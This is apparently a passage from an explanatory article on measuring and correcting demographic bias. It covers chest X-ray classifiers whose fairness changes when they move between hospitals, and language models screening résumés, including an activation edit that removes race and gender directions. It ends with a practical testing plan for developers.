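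The corrections worked on new patients from the Boston hospital. Ordinary networks had a 20-point age gap in missed cases of enlarged heart, and Group DRO and one of the adversarial methods could close it with about the same AUROC. The main drawback was in calibration. On "No Finding", networks with smaller age gaps had larger differences in calibration between age groups (R = −0.85), as expected from the conflict between equalized odds and calibration.

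### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

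Yang and colleagues explain a change in the gap with a simple identity:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate.

One network, trained in California to predict "No Finding", missed disease at almost the same rate in women and men there. When the researchers tested it on the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The gap at a new site equals the gap at the original site plus the change for one group minus the change for the other. Correcting the classifier at the original site reduces only the first of these terms, because the other two depend on how the move affects each group.

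### Choosing a network without data from the new hospital

A developer often has to choose a network before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from the Boston data alone. They first discarded networks whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining networks, for example the one with the smallest fairness gap or the one from which a probe recovered the attribute least well. Finally, they compared each pick with the network that was fairest at the new site, in 42 combinations of site, task and attribute.

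The obvious rule of choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston did worse on average than two rules that chose the network with the weakest encoding. When the researchers chose the network with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, the adversarial method that aims for marginal invariance gave the fairest results elsewhere.

One possible reason is that two effects can cancel, making a gap small. Suppose disease is harder to see in older patients' X-rays at the first hospital. A network that doesn't use age misses 20% of sick younger patients and 26% of sick older ones. A second network detects age and raises older patients' scores just enough to miss 20% of both groups. A second hospital has better scanners, so disease is equally visible at every age. There, the first network misses 20% of each group, while the second still raises older patients' scores and misses 20%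 of sick younger patients and 14% of sick older ones. Using the smallest-gap rule at the first hospital would have led to the second network, and using the weakest-encoding rule would have led to the first. But if both hospitals had the same scanners, the smallest-gap rule would have been right.

Luck is another possible reason. Each combination of task and attribute had 216 networks, and the smallest measured gap among them was probably small partly because of which patients happened to be in the test.

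The evidence for the weakest-encoding rule is less certain than the reported P values suggest. One of them is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to come from comparing 42 results with another 42, so the researchers seem to have tested thousands of resampled averages instead. The 42 results also overlap, because they come from the same pool of networks. Only one of the five outside collections recorded race, so race played a part in only eight of the 42 results.

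### Later tests of the X-ray result

Later studies have tested parts of this result, but none of those below repeats the comparison of rules. Askari and Golnari reduced encoding with LEACE and found smaller age gaps in underdiagnosis on X-rays from Stanford, while AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. With one model, the gap for patients over 80 changed direction, from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it. The results support weak encoding as a way to reduce gaps in the original setting, but the researchers did not repeat the erasure on their second collection, so the study does not show whether the benefit transfers to new settings.

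They also describe the fairness results on the second collection as different. Part of that difference comes from the choice of reference group, which was patients aged 60 to 80 at Stanford and 40 to 60 in the other collection. In both collections, the models underdiagnosed patients aged 40 to 60 more often than those aged 60 to 80, by roughly 6 to 10 points.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public foundation models. AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 classifiers when they pooled patients from different hospitals, but in none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The apparent difference in accuracy between races could therefore have come from differences between the hospitals, which had different proportions of each racial group.

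This problem affects part of the 2024 study, which merged its five outside collections to measure how well fairness transferred. Some of the age and sex gaps it found in the merged data may be differences between hospitals. The race results don't have this problem because they come from a single collection.

Within each hospital, error rates at the shared cutoff still differed by race. In Boston, the difference in false positive rates was significant in 107 of the 117 classifiers, with a median of 12 points. The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed disease, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall. Training a foundation model on racially balanced data did not help. The median difference across the two hospitals was about 9 or 10 points whether the model had trained on balanced data, on ordinary data or not at all. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore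 advise checking the cutoff before retraining a model, though they did not test whether new cutoffs would close the gaps. Their AUROC result also does not establish that there was no difference, because in Boston a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

A model's accuracy can also transfer less well than its fairness. This happened when the glaucoma detection model described in *FairEnc* (2026) was applied to other kinds of eye image, although the outside data allowed fairness to be tested only for age and gender.

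### Language models that screen résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

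In a simple version of this test, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates under 2 points in all four open models. The researchers then added a real company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

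The racial gap also depended on the combination of instructions. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning made the gap disappear, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The simple test may have looked reassuring partly because the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. If two groups are the same size and a model accepts 95% of all candidates, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can't exceed 10 points, even if every rejected candidate belongs to the same group. With the company details added, the acceptance rates fell to between 40% and 83%, which allowed a much larger gap.

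Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but an edit aimed only at race and gender greatly reduced the difference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the explanations. The researchers also found none when they examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one case, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that experience in military IT was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that this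 experience came from the military and government.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each piece of text. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ by race, and compute the average activation for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a race direction u.
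3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) / 2.
4. Replace every new activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

They do the same for gender and apply both edits at every layer. Suppose the two groups average 3 and 1 along the race direction. The midpoint is 2, so the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 2, whether it was 3.5 or 0.8, and leaves the components at right angles to it unchanged. Setting the value to zero would also remove the difference, but in early tests this badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because zero was far from the values they normally compute.

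This edit is close to mean-difference projection. One difference is that it divides by standard deviations, which tilts the direction, so the groups' averages may not match exactly afterward and a linear probe might still recover race. In the hiring tests, though, the edit always reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. It also worked on the college test, although the researchers found the directions using artificial examples that contained no résumés.

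The table gives the cost in points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates before and after the edit.

| Model | Loss on MMLU | Interview rate, simple test | Interview rate, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 86.9%, 85.5% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 95.2%, 94.9% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 92.8%, 94.6% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
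| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 85.6%, 84.9% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the removal of bias. Removing bias can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B, because raising one half of the candidates by 12 points to match the other half would raise the average by only 6. The edit probably also made this model less selective.

The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. The tests covered only Black and white candidates, men and women, and IT résumés without detailed job descriptions. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the size and direction of the gaps may differ today.

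### Internal differences that hiring rates do not reveal

Testing a model's decisions can also miss differences inside the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an "expertise direction" in three small open models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. They averaged the activations for sentences in which a user claims to be an expert, and separately for sentences from beginners. The difference between the two averages gives the direction, and a person's expertise score is how far the model's activation lies along it.

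The researchers asked the models work-related questions from 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman". The expertise score varied with race and gender, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed. Income affected both measures. Stating that the user worked in the relevant occupation generally reduced the differences. In a hiring test adapted from Karvonen and Marks, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the expertise scores did.

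Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the direction affects decisions by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate was 50% without any change, 75% with the direction added and 25% with it subtracted. The direction can therefore affect decisions, but the experiment does not show that the much smaller differences between demographic groups do. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model seems to have decided mostly on other grounds. As with X-rays, a model can encode an attribute without using it. An internal difference is still a good reason to test the model under more realistic conditions, where the difference might start to affect decisions.

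### A test plan

The first test should use the classifier as its users will. For a language model, that means using the employer's full prompt, usual form of answer and real acceptance rate. The developer should also test combinations of these details, because reasoning removed the racial gap in one prompt but not in a more selective one. For example, two forms of answer, three company descriptions, two levels of selectivity and four instructions make 48 combinations, which a program can run. The developer should look for gaps in both directions.

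The developer next tests indirect cues by removing names and pronouns, then changing colleges, clubs, languages or addresses one at a time. Some changes should keep the implied group the same, such as replacing Howard with Morehouse, to measure how much decisions change for reasons other than race. Nobody can edit an X-ray this way, so a hospital has to rely on residualisation and on comparing groups among images of the same type.

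The third test needs data from at least one other site. The developer should report each hospital separately and begin with the original cutoff, because a new hospital would probably use it. If error rates differ, the developer can try a cutoff chosen on local data. Testing each disease separately is also worthwhile. In the 2025 study of CheXzero, Yang and colleagues found a gap of more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings in Spanish X-rays.

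Confidence intervals must be calculated using patients, not images, as the unit, because images of the same patient are not independent. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among patients at random, so that any racial gap was due to chance. A test that used images as the unit still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, while one that resampled patients did so 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

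The samples must also be large. If a classifier misses about 20% of cases, measuring the difference in miss rates between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 490 sick patients in each group. For a disease that affects 3% of patients, that means about 16,000 patients per group.

The fourth test changes how common the outcome is in each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that equalized odds still holds after this change if people with the same label otherwise stay the same, while demographic parity and the accuracy of positive predictions can change. The lender in the earlier example approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, with a 12-point gap in approval rates. If it moves to a city where 30% of B repay instead of 50%, B's approval rate falls from 50% to 38% and the gap doubles to 24 points. The share of approved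 B members who repay falls from 80% to 63%.

A developer can simulate this without new data by reweighting existing cases. To lower repayment in group B from 50% to 30%, the developer gives each repayer in B a weight of 0.6 and each defaulter in B a weight of 1.4. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses similar weights to change the groups' shares of the population. But reweighting can't show whether a disease looks different at another hospital, because it reuses the same patients.

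The last step is to repeat the checks after release. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring each group's results. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing on outside data before approval. A new scanner, a rewritten prompt or an updated model should trigger another check.

The lender can get some early warnings before any loans fall due. If its error rates have not changed, an approval rate of 38% in B implies a repayment rate of (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 30%. It still needs repayment outcomes to check the error rates themselves. Because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, it may have to approve a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse.

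Fairness measurements also vary by chance. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), researchers drew 1,000 cases from a credit dataset and trained a classifier on them, repeating this 10,000 times. They report that fairness measures on data like these varied widely from sample to sample. A developer who checks every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if nothing has changed. It is better to set a stricter threshold in advance and confirm any alarm on new cases before changing the classifier.
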